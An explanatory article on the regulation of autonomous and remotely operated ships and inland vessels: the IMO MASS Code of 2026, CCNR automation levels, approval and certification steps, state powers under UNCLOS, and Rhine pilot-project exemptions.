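# Autonomous ships and inland vessels: who is accountable and who can take control when automated systems fail

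## What is an autonomous ship, and who normally answers for a ship?

An autonomous ship can do part of its crew's work, above all steering and keeping clear of other vessels, without a person deciding each action. At sea the official term is maritime autonomous surface ship, or MASS. The International Maritime Organization (IMO), the United Nations agency for shipping, adopted a voluntary safety code for these ships in May 2026, and it took effect on 1 July 2026. IMO's *International Code of Safety for Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships (MASS Code)* (2026) defines a MASS as a ship that "can operate independently of human interaction" to a varying degree. This can include both a fully crewed container ship with collision-avoidance software and a ship with nobody aboard, steered by someone in an office.

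Barges on rivers and canals have separate rules. The Central Commission for the Navigation of the Rhine (CCNR), an intergovernmental body, makes the rules for traffic and crews on that river. It also provides the secretariat of CESNI, the European committee that drafts technical and crew standards for inland vessels.

### Autopilot, remote control and autonomy

People use the word "autonomous" for three quite different arrangements.

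An ordinary autopilot moves the rudder to keep the ship on the heading an officer has set. More advanced equipment follows a line between points on an electronic chart. The inland version is the track guidance assistant (TGAIN), also called a track pilot, which keeps a barge on a set track through the bends of a river. All of these systems can work without information about other vessels. Someone in the wheelhouse keeps a lookout, decides when to give way and takes the helm if the equipment goes wrong.

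Remote control moves that person off the vessel. Kia (2026), in *Beyond Technology*, describes the system used by Seafar, an Antwerp company that operates inland vessels from shore. A remote operator sits in a remote operations centre, watches live camera pictures, charts and radar, and works a pair of joysticks. The commands travel over a mobile or satellite connection to a control system on the vessel. Such a vessel may have little or no automation, since a human still makes every decision.

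In the third arrangement, software makes the decisions. Sensors detect other vessels, a planning program picks a course and speed, and the result goes to the rudder and engine. IMO uses "autonomous" only for equipment designed and verified to determine control actions without human intervention under specified conditions. For example, a system verified to cross a particular bay in moderate wind is autonomous only under those conditions.

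The arrangements are easy to confuse because they share hardware. CCNR's *Explanatory note related to the international definition of levels of automation* (2022) explains that a vessel needs the same equipment to turn an electronic order into rudder movement whether the order comes from on board or from shore, and whether a human or a machine gives it. So a barge can be operated manually from shore, run with a crew and a high level of automation, or use any other combination. For this reason, CCNR removed remote control from its automation scale in the 2022 revision.

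In the preamble to its code, IMO states that "enhanced automation does not qualify a ship as a MASS". The test is whether autonomous or remotely operated technology augments or replaces functions that crew on board would otherwise perform. The code applies to cargo ships when the flag administration (the authority of the state where the ship is registered) considers the other rules impracticable or insufficient for the ship. A crewed ship on an ordinary autopilot remains conventional because it meets the existing rules, even though the autopilot does the helmsman's job and could meet a literal reading of the test. The flag administration decides doubtful cases.

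Two scales are in common use. IMO used four degrees of autonomy in its scoping exercise, a review of its existing treaties that it finished in 2021. CCNR's *International definition of levels of automation in inland navigation* (2022) defines six levels for inland vessels.

| Step | What happens | People the definition relies on |
|---|---|---|
| IMO degree 1 | Some processes run automatically, at times unsupervised | Seafarers on board, ready to take control |
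| IMO degree 2 | Operators elsewhere control the ship | Operators elsewhere, and seafarers on board |
| IMO degree 3 | Operators elsewhere control the ship | Operators elsewhere, nobody on board |
| IMO degree 4 | The ship's operating system decides and acts by itself | None named |
| CCNR level 0 | No automation, though radar or warnings may help | Boatmaster |
| CCNR level 1 | System steers, as with a basic TGAIN | Boatmaster, for everything else |
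| CCNR level 2 | System handles steering and propulsion | Boatmaster, for everything else |
| CCNR level 3 | System does all navigation, including collision avoidance | Boatmaster, who must respond to requests and failures |
| CCNR level 4 | As level 3, and the system copes with its own failures, in a set context such as a canal between two locks | None in that context |
| CCNR level 5 | As level 4, everywhere, locks included | None |

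The IMO degrees combine two things: where the people are and how much the machine decides. A ship that a person steers entirely by joystick from shore counts as degree 3, while a crewed ship with advanced collision avoidance may be only degree 1. The CCNR levels rank only how much is automated. The most important step for responsibility is from level 3 to level 4, where the duty to deal with a failure passes from the boatmaster to the system. A vessel can also change level during a voyage. Instead of degrees, the IMO's MASS Code uses "modes of operation", which are autonomous or remotely operated, with or without persons on board. A ship may use several modes in one voyage.

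### The parties behind a conventional ship

The master commands a sea-going ship and is responsible for its safe operation, normally even when a local pilot is aboard to advise. On an inland vessel, the boatmaster has this role. When a ship causes damage, claimants usually pursue the owner, because the owner is generally liable for the crew's mistakes.

Owners often hand the daily running of a ship to someone else. The International Safety Management (ISM) Code, IMO's rulebook for how shipping firms organise safety, calls whoever is responsible for operating the ship "the Company", which may be the owner, a management firm or a charterer. The Company writes the procedures, provides qualified crew and must name a person ashore whom the crew can contact about safety problems.

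Three kinds of state have authority over a ship. The flag state's administration approves and certifies the ship and sets its minimum crew. A coastal state can regulate traffic in the waters off its shore, within the limits of the law of the sea. A port state can inspect foreign ships in its harbours and detain unsafe ones.

Classification societies do much of the technical checking. These private or non-governmental bodies set standards for hulls, machinery and, lately, software, and they survey ships on behalf of flag administrations. The classification society ClassNK certified the Japanese container ship *Genbu* as an autonomous ship on 26 January 2026, and the transport ministry then approved it (The Nippon Foundation, 2026). The last party is the liability insurer, typically a "P&I club" (protection and indemnity), a mutual association of shipowners that covers its members' liabilities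 to other people.

Three treaties carry most of the safety law at sea:

- SOLAS, the International Convention for the Safety of Life at Sea (1974), covers how a ship is built, its equipment and its operation, and requires enough crew for safety. It also makes the ISM Code binding.
- The collision regulations (1972) are the rules of the road. They determine which vessel gives way, what lights it shows and how it keeps a lookout.
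- STCW (1978) sets standards of training, certification and watchkeeping for seafarers.

The MASS Code supplements these treaties and replaces none of them.

### How much of this is in service

The number of fully crewless or remotely operated ships is still limited, according to IMO's *New international framework will regulate ships* (2026), though the number of successful trials is growing. The best-known autonomous vessels all sail with people on board.

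The *Yara Birkeland*, the oldest of the famous cases, is a battery-powered ship with room for 120 twenty-foot containers. It carries fertiliser from Yara's plant at Porsgrunn in southern Norway to the port of Brevik. In 2017 its technology supplier, Kongsberg, planned fully autonomous operation for 2020. The ship entered commercial service in April 2022 with a crew aboard, and BIMCO (2022), a shipowners' association, expected the crew to move ashore in 2023. According to a later account from Kongsberg, the ship still has a crew of three, down from five, and a cut to two is planned. People are always on the bridge, in the same account, because the law requires it.

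The main job to move ashore is the chief engineer's work of watching the machinery. Kongsberg describes a trial, overseen by the classification society DNV and the Norwegian Maritime Authority, in which one person on land does this for the *Yara Birkeland* and two electric cargo vessels, *Marit* and *Therese*. Workboat365's *Massterly Reaches Three-Vessel Remote Supervision Milestone* reports that the trial reached three vessels at once in February 2026, with bridge teams aboard. Krogness writes in *Autonomous Technology Makes it Possible to be a Mariner* that *Marit* still had two people on board in July 2026, pending final approval. Krogness also describes the 24-metre *Reach Remote 1*, which sails with no one on board, but it surveys the seabed and carries no freight.

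Japan has gone further with software that navigates. The Nippon Foundation launched its MEGURI 2040 programme in February 2020 and ran trials with six vessels in early 2022. The second stage has four vessels, all in commercial operation, and The Nippon Foundation's *World's 1st Simultaneous Monitoring and Support for Multiple Autonomous Vessels* (2026) gives their routes and inspection dates. The ferry *Olympia Dream Seto*, which links Shin-Okayama with the island of Shodoshima, passed the ministry's inspection in December 2025. *Genbu*, which runs between Kobe and Tokyo, passed in January 2026. The *Hokuren Maru No. 2*, which carries farm produce between Kushiro and Hitachi, and the small container ship *Mikage*, which runs between Kobe and Nagoya, passed in March. The ferry takes up to 500 passengers, and the *Hokuren Maru No. 2* is almost 174 metres long (The Nippon Foundation, 2026).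 All but *Genbu*, which was new, are existing ships with added equipment. Two shore centres can support several of the ships at once, one at the electronics maker Furuno in Nishinomiya and the other in a trailer that a truck can tow away from a disaster.

The foundation describes the ships as "Level 4", a term borrowed from cars for navigation without human intervention in a designated area under certain conditions. Level 4 ships can still have a crew on board. NYK (2026), a Japanese shipping company, explains the two inspections behind the ferry's approval. After the first, at the design stage, humans must take part in every task of the navigation system. After the second, the ship may operate autonomously "with onboard crew only", meaning that the system's developers no longer have to come along. JST (the Japan Science and Technology Agency) reports that the ferry's operator intends to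 use the autonomous functions fully once the crew knows them better. The Nippon Foundation has given two very different versions of the programme's goal for 2040. In March it wanted autonomous navigation to account for half of domestic shipping, and in August it wrote of making half the coastal fleet crewless.

*Inland navigation* (2026) notes that remote control is the more popular approach on European inland waterways. The CCNR approved the first remotely operated vessels on the Rhine in 2023. Kia reports that more than 55 vessels have Seafar's equipment and that they have operated for more than 25,000 hours in total. Vessels with this equipment may still carry a full crew.

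Belgium has the most experience with crewless and remotely controlled inland vessels. The CCNR inventory of automation projects has at least 48 entries, many of them pure research, but it also includes Flemish trials in which small Watertruck barges had permission from March 2021 to sail in the Westhoek with nobody on board and full control from shore. Larger vessels keep some crew, although *River Drone 1* and its nine near-identical sisters, each more than 100 metres long, have the technology to run without personnel, according to Baird Maritime's *River Drone 1*. The 110-metre *Novandi 2* began sailing in Wallonia in March 2026 with its captains in Antwerp and Charleroi. Helmsmen and sailors stay aboard and can intervene manually, according to newmobility.news' *First remote-controlled cargo barge sets sail on Walloon waterways* (2026).

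The same technology is being tested across the border. HGK Shipping's *Walcheren*, which carries hazardous goods, has a one-year Flemish permit to sail with one shipmaster and one sailor. The rules previously required two shipmasters. In the Dutch and German trials, however, the shipmasters had to remain on board, according to Transport Journal (2026). Germany's first remote centre for inland vessels, in Duisburg, opened with three workstations for skippers and one for a traffic controller, according to Splash247's *Seafar starts up Germany’s first remote-controlled inland waterway shipping centre*.

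Self-navigating barges are at an earlier stage. In June 2026 an automated system undocked the 135-metre *Letitia*, took it across the port of Rotterdam among ordinary traffic and docked it again. The Maritime Executive's *Rotterdam Demonstration Marks Milestone in Autonomous Inland Shipping* adds that the suppliers are building parts of the system into products that assist the skipper, who remains ultimately responsible.

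### Rules written for a crew

The crews are still aboard partly because the technology is young and partly because the law was written for crewed ships. IMO acknowledges in the code's preamble that its existing instruments are based on a required minimum number of people on board, and that the accepted norms on "onboard manual intervention and control" need some adjustment. This assumption appears in all three treaties. Under SOLAS, a ship on automatic steering in heavy traffic or poor visibility must allow a person to take manual control immediately. The collision regulations require a lookout "by sight and hearing". STCW requires the officer of the watch to be physically present on the bridge or in a room directly connected with it. Inland law is similar, which is why the *Novandi 2* needed a legal exemption to sail without a captain on board.

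These rules still apply to a ship without a crew. An automated ship is still legally a ship, a legal expert told PierNext, the Port of Barcelona's online magazine, but the law on who counts as master, crew or remote operator is unsettled. IMO's 2021 review listed the meaning of "master" and "crew" among its most urgent questions. Under the new code, as IMO summarizes it, the master keeps overall responsibility at all times, even when not on board. If the connection fails, a master ashore can therefore be responsible for a ship whose wheel, anchor and engine controls are out of reach.

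## Who decides what an autonomous ship may do at sea?

The flag administration decides what each autonomous ship may do. IMO does not approve ships itself. Its MASS Code gives administrations a procedure for judging ships but does not list permitted uses, so an owner who wants to move the bridge watch ashore must persuade the flag administration that the ship will be as safe as a conventional one. Other states have a say when the ship enters their waters or needs a berth.

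### What the code covers

Because the code is voluntary, IMO only "invites" governments to give effect to it, and the provisions use "should" where a binding code would use "shall". A state can apply the code as it stands, adopt parts of it into national law or not use it at all. However, IMO drafted the code with a view to making it mandatory later.

The code applies to cargo ships that fall under chapter I of SOLAS. It excludes high-speed cargo craft, warships, naval auxiliaries and other government ships on non-commercial service. It also excludes passenger ships, such as the Japanese ferry *Olympia Dream Seto*.

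The reference to chapter I limits the code's scope, because that chapter generally covers only ships on international voyages and excludes cargo ships under 500 gross tonnage (a measure of a ship's internal volume). The best-known autonomous ships, the *Yara Birkeland* and the Japanese cargo ships, trade between ports in their own countries, so the code doesn't cover them unless their governments choose to apply it. The IMO resolution invites governments to apply the code to smaller ships "as far as practicable", but contains no such invitation for passenger ships.

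The code applies to a ship's functions individually, so it can cover one function even if people on board handle all the others. The principles in its second part, such as those on certificates, risk assessment and human oversight, always apply. The third part has separate chapters on subjects such as navigation, connectivity, fire protection and anchoring, and the administration can agree to waive chapters that do not fit the ship. For example, it could waive the navigation chapter for a crewed ship whose only shore-based function is engine monitoring.

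### From first design to approval

Suppose a company wants a container ship to cross a stretch of open sea with nobody on the bridge and a remote operator keeping watch from an office. The applicant, which may be the company, the shipyard or another party, is called the "submitter" and goes through five steps under the code.

The first step is preliminary design development. The submitter files early design documents, a concept of operations that describes what the ship is meant to do and how, and a rough risk assessment that identifies the functions whose failure would be most dangerous. The submitter also drafts an "approval basis", which sets out the requirements the ship will later have to meet. Everyone expects this document to change a lot.

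The second step, preliminary design approval, requires much more detailed paperwork. A full risk assessment covers every function that the remote or autonomous operation affects. A task allocation summary sets out what humans and systems each do in normal, abnormal and emergency situations, in enough detail for the administration to judge the operators' workload. A regulatory gap analysis lists each existing rule the ship departs from and justifies the alternative. The submitter also needs a test plan that accounts for wrong or unexpected inputs, faults in one system that affect another, and cyber protection.

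Our container ship appears to fall short of STCW, which requires the officer of the watch to be on the bridge or in a directly connected room. Under the code, the administration may treat a remote operations centre as a location directly associated with the bridge, even if the centre is hundreds of kilometres away. According to IMO's *Report of the Maritime Safety Committee on its 111th session* (2026), one delegation objected that nobody yet had enough experience with such centres to decide this, and that the new text should not change existing mandatory requirements. The working group kept the provision. This reading of "directly associated" is generous, and because the code is voluntary, other parties to STCW do not have to accept it.

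Testing is the third step. IMO recommends model tests or simulations before the whole ship goes to sea, but simulation should not replace full-scale testing. Remote operators should take part in realistic scenarios before the ship gets its certificates. The submitter sends the administration each test procedure in advance and a report afterwards. Poor results can lead to changes in the design, the approval basis or the test plan.

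The fourth step is final approval. The submitter summarises why the ship is equivalent to a conventional one, declares that it meets the approval basis, and proposes what surveyors should inspect in later years. The fifth step is operation, under any conditions the administration has attached. The steps can overlap, and an administration may accept a different process.

The standard throughout is the level of safety, security and environmental protection "expected of a conventional ship", which the code does not quantify. The submitter and the administration agree on the evaluation criteria for each ship, so two administrations could reach different conclusions about the same design. The submitter also produces most of the evidence, and the code allows outside verification but does not require it. This flexibility is sensible for a technology that is changing quickly, but it works only if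 the administration has people who can challenge a submitter's risk assessment. According to IMO, some delegations at the May 2026 session warned that many developing countries lack the technical expertise and institutions to oversee these ships.

### The ship's limits and each system's limits

The concept of operations is the document the administration consults at every step. IMO's template covers which functions are autonomous or remote in each phase of the voyage, who supervises them and from where, how many remote operations centres there are, how control passes between them, and how many people the operation needs.

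It also contains the operational envelope, the conditions and limits within which the whole ship may operate. These include wind, sea state, visibility, daylight, areas with adequate communications coverage, and traffic density. The template's example of a traffic limit is a maximum number of ships within six nautical miles.

An operational design domain is narrower and describes the conditions in which one system works as intended. For example, a camera system that spots small boats might work only when visibility is better than two miles. If fog cuts visibility below that, the camera is outside its design domain. But the ship may still be inside its envelope if the approved arrangements allow it to continue slowly with a remote operator watching the radar. The code calls this a degraded state. If the radar then fails and no approved way of keeping a lookout is left, the ship has left its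 envelope and should enter a fallback state, a predefined state meant to keep it from doing harm.

A ship can leave its operational envelope while all its systems are working, for example by sailing into heavier traffic than the envelope allows. Checking each piece of equipment would not reveal this, so the approval has to cover the ship as a whole. Each autonomous or remotely operated system should also be able to detect whether it is still within its own design domain.

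An envelope cannot exclude people entirely. The crew or remote operators in charge should always be able and prepared to take over autonomous functions. Friedman (2026), in *A new International Code of Safety for Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships*, points out that this is hard to reconcile with the code's definition of "autonomous", and doubts whether a completely autonomous function can exist under the code in practice, though I would put it less strongly.

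A function can run for hours without human intervention and still meet the definition, as long as somebody is ready to step in. But a ship of the fourth IMO degree of autonomy, whose operating system decides everything with no human on standby, could not get a certificate under this text. Friedman also reads the minimum safe manning requirement as requiring people on board. The adopted code is less strict, because the manning document can assign a position to a remote operator.

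### Certificates for the ship and for the shore

A ship that passes receives a MASS Safety Certificate in addition to its ordinary SOLAS certificates. The flag administration or an organisation it recognises, typically a classification society, issues the certificate. The attached MASS Record is more useful. Under IMO's model form, it lists the autonomous and remote functions, who performs and supervises each one, the ship's limits and fallback states, every authorised departure from other rules, and the approved remote operations centres. A port inspector or accident investigator can compare the record with what the ship was doing.

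The remote operations centre also needs a separate certificate for each ship it operates. The accompanying record states the quality of the connection that the administration accepted and any restrictions on the centre, such as the number of control stations. The form has a field for the centre's "physical address or other", which could cover a centre like the Japanese one in a trailer.

Each ship's flag administration issues these certificates, wherever the centre is. A centre in Norway with ships flagged in Liberia, Japan and Denmark would deal with three foreign administrations, all of which would have to approve its plan for dividing watches and other tasks among the ships.

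If an administration withdraws a centre's certificate, it should review the ship's own certificate and any others it has issued to that centre, but the provision does not cover certificates issued by other flag states. A centre that one state has found unfit could therefore keep operating ships for another, at least until the second state finds out and acts.

The firm that runs the centre can also be separate from the Company that operates the ship under the ISM Code. If the administration agrees, this firm can have its own safety management system and certificates for it. The ship's Company must still document how the tasks are divided.

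Surveyors inspect both the ship and the centre every year, on the same schedule as for the SOLAS certificates. A certificate lapses if the surveys do not take place or if the ship changes flag. After a change of flag, the new administration must satisfy itself that the ship complies.

Since a ship cannot complete full-scale tests without sailing, the code also lets the administration issue provisional certificates. It can do so once the individual systems have passed their tests and it has accepted any simulation results. The certificates are valid only for a stated period and area. During the trial the ship should have additional safeguards, such as a different mode of operation from the final design. For example, a ship designed to sail without a crew could carry one.

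### Changes that reopen the approval

An approval rests on assumptions about the ship, its software and the people who operate it. If a change alters the concept of operations, the submitter should repeat the affected part of the risk assessment, and the administration may decide how much work this involves.

IMO gives the example of a remote operations centre with approval to control one ship. If the owner adds a second ship, the assumptions behind the first approval may need to be reviewed. The first ship has not changed, but its operator now has less attention to give it. This is a practical question in Norway, where one person ashore watches the machinery of three vessels in the *Yara Birkeland* trial.

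Major changes also require an additional survey. The code's examples include repairs after a serious failure, a change to the ship's list of remote operations centres, and software updates that may affect the "compatibility, security and stability" of any system. The survey provisions do not specify who decides whether an update is of this kind. A software supplier might consider an update minor even though it changes how early the ship gives way, which the crews of other ships in the channel would consider major. A separate provision helps a little, because it states that the concept of operations should be re-evaluated after any change in hardware, software, operations or management.

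### What coastal and port states can refuse

Under the United Nations Convention on the Law of the Sea (UNCLOS), other states' powers over a ship depend on where it is, so a flag state's approval does not bind them everywhere.

A state's powers over foreign ships are strongest in its own ports. Foreign merchant ships have no general right to enter another state's ports, so a port state can set its own conditions for an autonomous ship or turn it away.

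In the territorial sea, which extends up to 12 nautical miles from the coast, foreign ships have a right of innocent passage, which means they may pass through as long as they do not threaten the coastal state's peace, good order or security. The coastal state can regulate traffic there, but article 21 of UNCLOS does not let it impose its own rules on the design, construction, manning or equipment of foreign ships unless those rules give effect to generally accepted international ones. It therefore cannot require foreign ships to have a crew on the bridge on the basis of its national law alone.

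A coastal state could argue that SOLAS and STCW already require a crew on board. The flag state would reply that it has approved an equivalent arrangement. The MASS Code does not settle this argument, because it is doubtful that a new and voluntary code counts as "generally accepted". A binding version would greatly strengthen the flag state's position. In international straits, where ships have a stronger right of transit passage, the coastal state has even less scope to object.

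Friedman raises another possible ground for refusal. An autonomous ship carries cameras and other sensors and constantly exchanges data with the shore. It might unintentionally gather sensitive information, or interfere with the coastal state's communications, and its passage might then no longer be innocent. However, UNCLOS refers to acts "aimed at" collecting information or interfering with communications, and accidental collection does not easily fit that wording. A suspicious coastal state may still claim that the collection was deliberate, and with nobody aboard the ship, it would be hard to prove otherwise on the spot.

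In its resolution, IMO urges governments to facilitate the safe operation of these ships, but only if they are satisfied that a ship complies with the code and with any additional measures necessary within their jurisdictions. A reluctant government therefore has wide discretion to withhold acceptance.

During the May session, a state that IMO does not name reiterated its right to regulate the entry of autonomous ships into its "jurisdictional waters". It also stressed the responsibilities of flag states and masters, and liability, possibly including strict liability (liability without proof of fault) for ships with more autonomy. UNCLOS does not define "jurisdictional waters". If the phrase means ports and internal waters, the claim is uncontroversial. If it extends to the exclusive economic zone, which can reach 200 nautical miles from the coast, the claim conflicts with ships' freedom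 of navigation there.

Before the code was adopted, some participants were unsure whether the flag state or the coastal state should issue provisional certificates for trials, and IMO's report records the view that the code should clarify this first. The adopted text gives the task to "the Administration", which in SOLAS means the flag state's government. The same administration specifies the test area. The provisions on provisional certificates do not mention the coastal state's consent, but a company planning a trial off a foreign coast would be wise to ask for it.

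### National approval regimes

For ships on domestic routes, the government that approves the ship usually also controls the waters it sails in. Countries have handled approval in different ways.

Japan approves autonomous ships through its ordinary system of ship inspections. The transport ministry inspects ships under the Ship Safety Act, and ClassNK does much of the technical assessment. All four ships in the second stage of the MEGURI 2040 programme were approved this way.

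In Norway, the Norwegian Maritime Authority decides case by case what an autonomous ship may do, under the Ship Safety and Security Act. In a 2020 circular, it asked applicants for a concept of operations and a series of risk and design documents, similar to what the MASS Code now calls for. Automation has advanced one function at a time, beginning with the machinery watch.

The United Kingdom began with small craft. The third edition of its Workboat Code, in force since December 2023, has an annex for remotely operated vessels with nobody on board, so an operator can work to published requirements instead of negotiating each one with the Maritime and Coastguard Agency. But the code covers only vessels less than 24 metres long, far smaller than the cargo ships IMO has in mind.

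A South Korean law specifically for autonomous ships took effect in January 2025. It lets the government designate sea areas for trials and exempt ships there from parts of the ordinary law on ship safety and crews.

The Japanese and Norwegian regimes have achieved the most in cargo shipping, but the approved ships described earlier still have people on board in both countries. Britain's rules allow boats to operate with no crew on board, but only where an accident is likely to do less damage.

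### The road to a binding code

IMO wants to make the code mandatory through a new chapter XVI of SOLAS. It says drafting of the mandatory version is due to begin in 2028. Under the road map annexed to IMO's report of the May session, the committee would adopt that version in 2030, and it would enter into force on 1 January 2032.

IMO reports that several delegations called this timetable unrealistic and suggested 2036 for entry into force. The working group admitted that entry into force in 2032 was ambitious but kept 2030 as the target for adoption, noting that it might have to revisit the date. The road map includes a point at which IMO will assess how mature the text is and may change the date of entry into force.

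During the years in between, called an "experience-building phase", governments and industry report on how the voluntary code works in practice. Separate strands of work cover collecting the data, analysing it and drafting the mandatory rules. Nine other IMO committees and sub-committees are to review the code for their own subjects, such as training, communications and liability. Training will take longer to settle than most subjects. The voluntary code has only general provisions on it, with guidance to follow during the experience-building phase and binding standards for remote operators later.

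Governments and industry have proposed different ways to run the phase. Japan proposed a standard feedback form with three categories of information. South Korea wanted three stages, modelled on IMO's approach to its ballast water rules. One Sea, an industry association for autonomous shipping, asked for strict deadlines and a record of obstacles to the technology. Some delegations replied in effect that meeting the 2030 date should not take priority over the quality of the rules.

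Those who favor a slower timetable have a point about the evidence. The phase is meant to show how ships perform under the code, but the ships with the most experience carry crews and sail on domestic routes, which the code doesn't cover. Their results will help only if governments choose to report them, and will show little about what happens when nobody is on board to correct a mistake. But a delay to 2036 would leave each flag state free for another four years to decide how much of the code to follow.

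In May the working group ran out of time to draft a framework for the phase, so the task passed to the Maritime Safety Committee's next session, MSC 112, scheduled for 14 to 18 December 2026. As of 5 December, that session has not yet met. Its working group on autonomous ships is due to draft the framework, a reporting template and the specifications for a shared database. Until those exist, administrations that approve ships under the code have no common form for reporting what they learn. The session will not make the code binding, because the SOLAS amendments up for adoption there concern chapters II-1 and V.

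## Who decides what an automated vessel may do on inland waterways?

No single authority can approve an automated barge for the whole of Europe. At sea, the flag administration judges the ship as a whole, but on inland waterways different bodies decide on equipment, crew and traffic rules, and the traffic rules can change when a barge leaves a river for a canal. Europe has no permanent technical requirements for remote operation yet, so remotely operated barges on the Rhine sail under individual exemptions.

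### Who makes which rules

The CCNR has the strongest powers, but only on the Rhine. These powers come from the Act of Mannheim, an 1868 treaty whose current parties are Belgium, France, Germany, the Netherlands and Switzerland. *A Conceptual Framework for Regulating Autonomous Inland Shipping in Europe* (Orzechowski, 2026) explains that the CCNR can adopt binding rules on vessels, crews and traffic, and that the states along the river may not restrict navigation with their own safety rules. Germany, for example, could not ban automatic steering on its stretch of the Rhine if the CCNR allowed it.

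The European Union shares power over transport with its member states. It legislates on vessels' technical requirements and crew qualifications, but not on day-to-day traffic rules, which lawyers call police regulations.

The EU and the CCNR used to have overlapping and sometimes different requirements for vessels and crews. CESNI now drafts one set of standards for both. These standards, ES-TRIN for vessels and ES-QIN for crew qualifications, become binding only when EU or CCNR law refers to them. Each member state has one vote in CESNI. The EU has no vote, so its member states speak for it jointly. EU Monitor's *Legal provisions of COM(2024)391* (2024) sets out the European Commission's proposal that they do so for the 2025 edition of ES-TRIN.

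The Danube Commission recommends the CESNI standards and a common set of traffic rules to its members. EU law requires the EU members among them to apply ES-TRIN anyway. France, Germany and Luxembourg make the traffic rules for the Moselle through the Moselle Commission. On most other waterways, national or regional authorities decide, and a small area can have several. *Regulatory framework analysis for the unmanned inland waterway vessel* (Nzengu, Faivre and colleagues, 2021) lists three waterway authorities in Flanders. De Vlaamse Waterweg is responsible for inland navigation, two other bodies look after the routes to the seaports, and the ports control the water in their own territory.

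| Question | On the Rhine | On other EU waterways |
|---|---|---|
| Construction and equipment | ES-TRIN, through the CCNR's inspection rules | ES-TRIN, through an EU directive |
| Crew qualifications | ES-QIN, through the CCNR's personnel rules | ES-QIN, through an EU directive |
| Crew size | CCNR | National governments |
| Traffic, including who must be at the helm | CCNR | National or regional authorities, or the Moselle Commission on the Moselle |
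| Exemptions from ES-TRIN | National inspection body, on a CCNR recommendation | National inspection body, on a European Commission act |

### One barge, four permissions

Suppose an operator in Antwerp steers a barge from a Flemish canal through the Netherlands to the Rhine, up the river to Duisburg and into the German canals. The barge's certificate and the operator's boatmaster qualification can be used along the whole route because every authority along the way relies on the same CESNI standards. An exemption from ES-TRIN granted under EU law is also valid throughout the EU, according to Nzengu and colleagues.

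Permission to steer from shore is harder to extend across a border, because steering from shore departs from the traffic rules. De Vlaamse Waterweg decides for the Flemish canal, or the port authority does if the barge loads in the docks. Rijkswaterstaat, the Dutch waterway authority, decides for the connecting Dutch canals. On the Rhine, the barge needs a national permit based on a CCNR recommendation. The GDWS, the federal waterways authority, decides for the German canals. An operator steering the barge from Antwerp therefore needs four permissions.

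Even with all four, the owner of the barge that Nzengu and colleagues studied could not run it around the clock. The owner wanted the barge, a 50-metre pallet carrier near Antwerp, to sail day and night with nobody on board, but barges there could normally sail only between 6 a.m. and 10 p.m. They also had to contact the staff of locks and movable bridges, which had their own opening hours.

### How an exemption comes about

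According to CESNI (2019), an owner who wants to depart from ES-TRIN must first apply to the national authority, and they decide together whether the vessel should have a Rhine or a Union certificate. For a Rhine certificate, the member state asks the CCNR for a recommendation. For a Union certificate, the member state applies to the CESNI Committee, which gives an opinion, and the European Commission then adopts an implementing act. In both cases the national inspection body gives the final approval, and each vessel in a series needs its own approval.

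Remote operation on the Rhine also requires exemptions from the traffic rules. One CCNR recommendation can cover both kinds of exemption, but the permit itself remains national. Transport Journal (2025) reports that HGK Shipping tested remote control on the Rhine with a Belgian permit based on CCNR recommendations, even though the Rhine does not flow through Belgium.

In December 2023 the CCNR adopted recommendations for three pilot projects: the pushed convoys *Privilege* and *Reinhold Deymann* and the motor vessel *Perseverance*. CCNR's *Plenary Session Autumn 2025* (2025) announced six more: the motor vessels *Ernst Kramer* and *Blue Marlin*, the tankers *Volharding 1*, *Volharding 3* and *Volharding 17*, and *Privilege* for a second time. An operator ashore may control these vessels only at certain times and on defined stretches of the river. A minimum crew stays on duty on board. The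 boatmaster on board can intervene at any time and has ultimate responsibility. The projects must deliver regular evaluation reports.

Two more vessels, *Progres* and *Freienstein*, followed in 2026, also with a full crew. CCNR's *Plenary Session Spring 2026* (2026) describes them as the first remotely operated vessels with dangerous goods, which is true under the CCNR's recommendations but not across Europe, since the *Walcheren* carries hazardous goods under a Flemish permit.

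The CCNR can approve a pilot project without a plenary session. Its members accepted the recommendation for *Progres* in writing on 20 April 2026, and the June plenary only took note of it. The CCNR holds two plenary sessions a year and scheduled the latest for 3 December 2026.

### What the *Progres* recommendation requires

CCNR's *Session de printemps 2026 Résolutions adoptées* (2026) contains the full text for *Progres*. The text permits exemptions until 20 April 2029. Three of the exemptions are from the traffic rules, mainly the requirements for a clear view and for someone at the helm. The others cover many ES-TRIN articles, including those on steering gear, navigation lights, radio and alarms.

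*Progres* may sail under remote control on almost 600 kilometres of the Rhine, from Karlsruhe in Germany to Gorinchem in the Netherlands, except for about 29 kilometres between Bingen and St. Goar, where the river runs through a narrow, winding gorge. It may not sail under remote control as part of a convoy. The operator can work from any of five centres in three countries: Seafar's own in Antwerp, Charleroi and Duisburg, and two that shipping companies run under agreements with Seafar.

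Twenty-seven conditions apply, and several define the roles of the two people who can steer. The boatmaster on board keeps full responsibility, has authority over the operator ashore and must be able to take back control immediately at any time. The boatmaster must also be able to follow the operator's radio traffic with other vessels. The operator too needs a boatmaster's certificate, and special authorisation for any stretch that requires it. The operator may use automatic track guidance from shore only with access to all the equipment's functions, including its alarms.

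A watch alarm checks that a crew member is in the wheelhouse. After three minutes without a response it shows a light, after four it sounds, and after five it alerts the whole vessel. If the vessel carries dangerous goods, the boatmaster must be in the wheelhouse and an expert in transporting them must be on board. The conditions for other vessels are looser than they first appear, because any crew member can respond to the alarm, and a boatmaster who was in the engine room would find it hard to take over "without delay".

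The CCNR acknowledges that the operator may see only part of the situation, the remote control equipment may fail, and the boatmaster may take over too late. It expects the extra sensors and additional staff ashore to make up for these risks.

The conditions also require that the authorities can find out at any time which operator is steering and from which centre, and that the same information is available on board. Officials from the Rhine states and Belgium can join voyages, visit the centre and obtain voyage data. The authority must be told of any technical or organisational change without delay, if possible before it takes effect.

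However, the CCNR does not publish the annexes, which contain the risk-reduction measures, the training plan and the details of each exemption. The public can therefore find out who is responsible for *Progres*, but not exactly which safeguards the companies have promised.

### When can the crew become smaller?

Companies want remote control mainly because boatmasters are scarce, and a permit that keeps the full crew on board does little about that.

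Germany has been cautious. In May 2025 the GDWS gave HGK a six-month permit for a convoy of two vessels, *Niedersachsen 2* and *Hannover*, on the canals between Scharnebeck and Salzgitter. Transport Journal describes it as the first permit for remote operation under German inland waterway rules. The remote operator worked from Duisburg, and a full crew stayed on board. HGK hoped to move to a reduced crew soon after the trial, but shipmasters were still on board during its German trials in 2026.

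Belgium has gone further, by letting the *Walcheren* sail with one shipmaster instead of two and the *Novandi 2* with its captains ashore.

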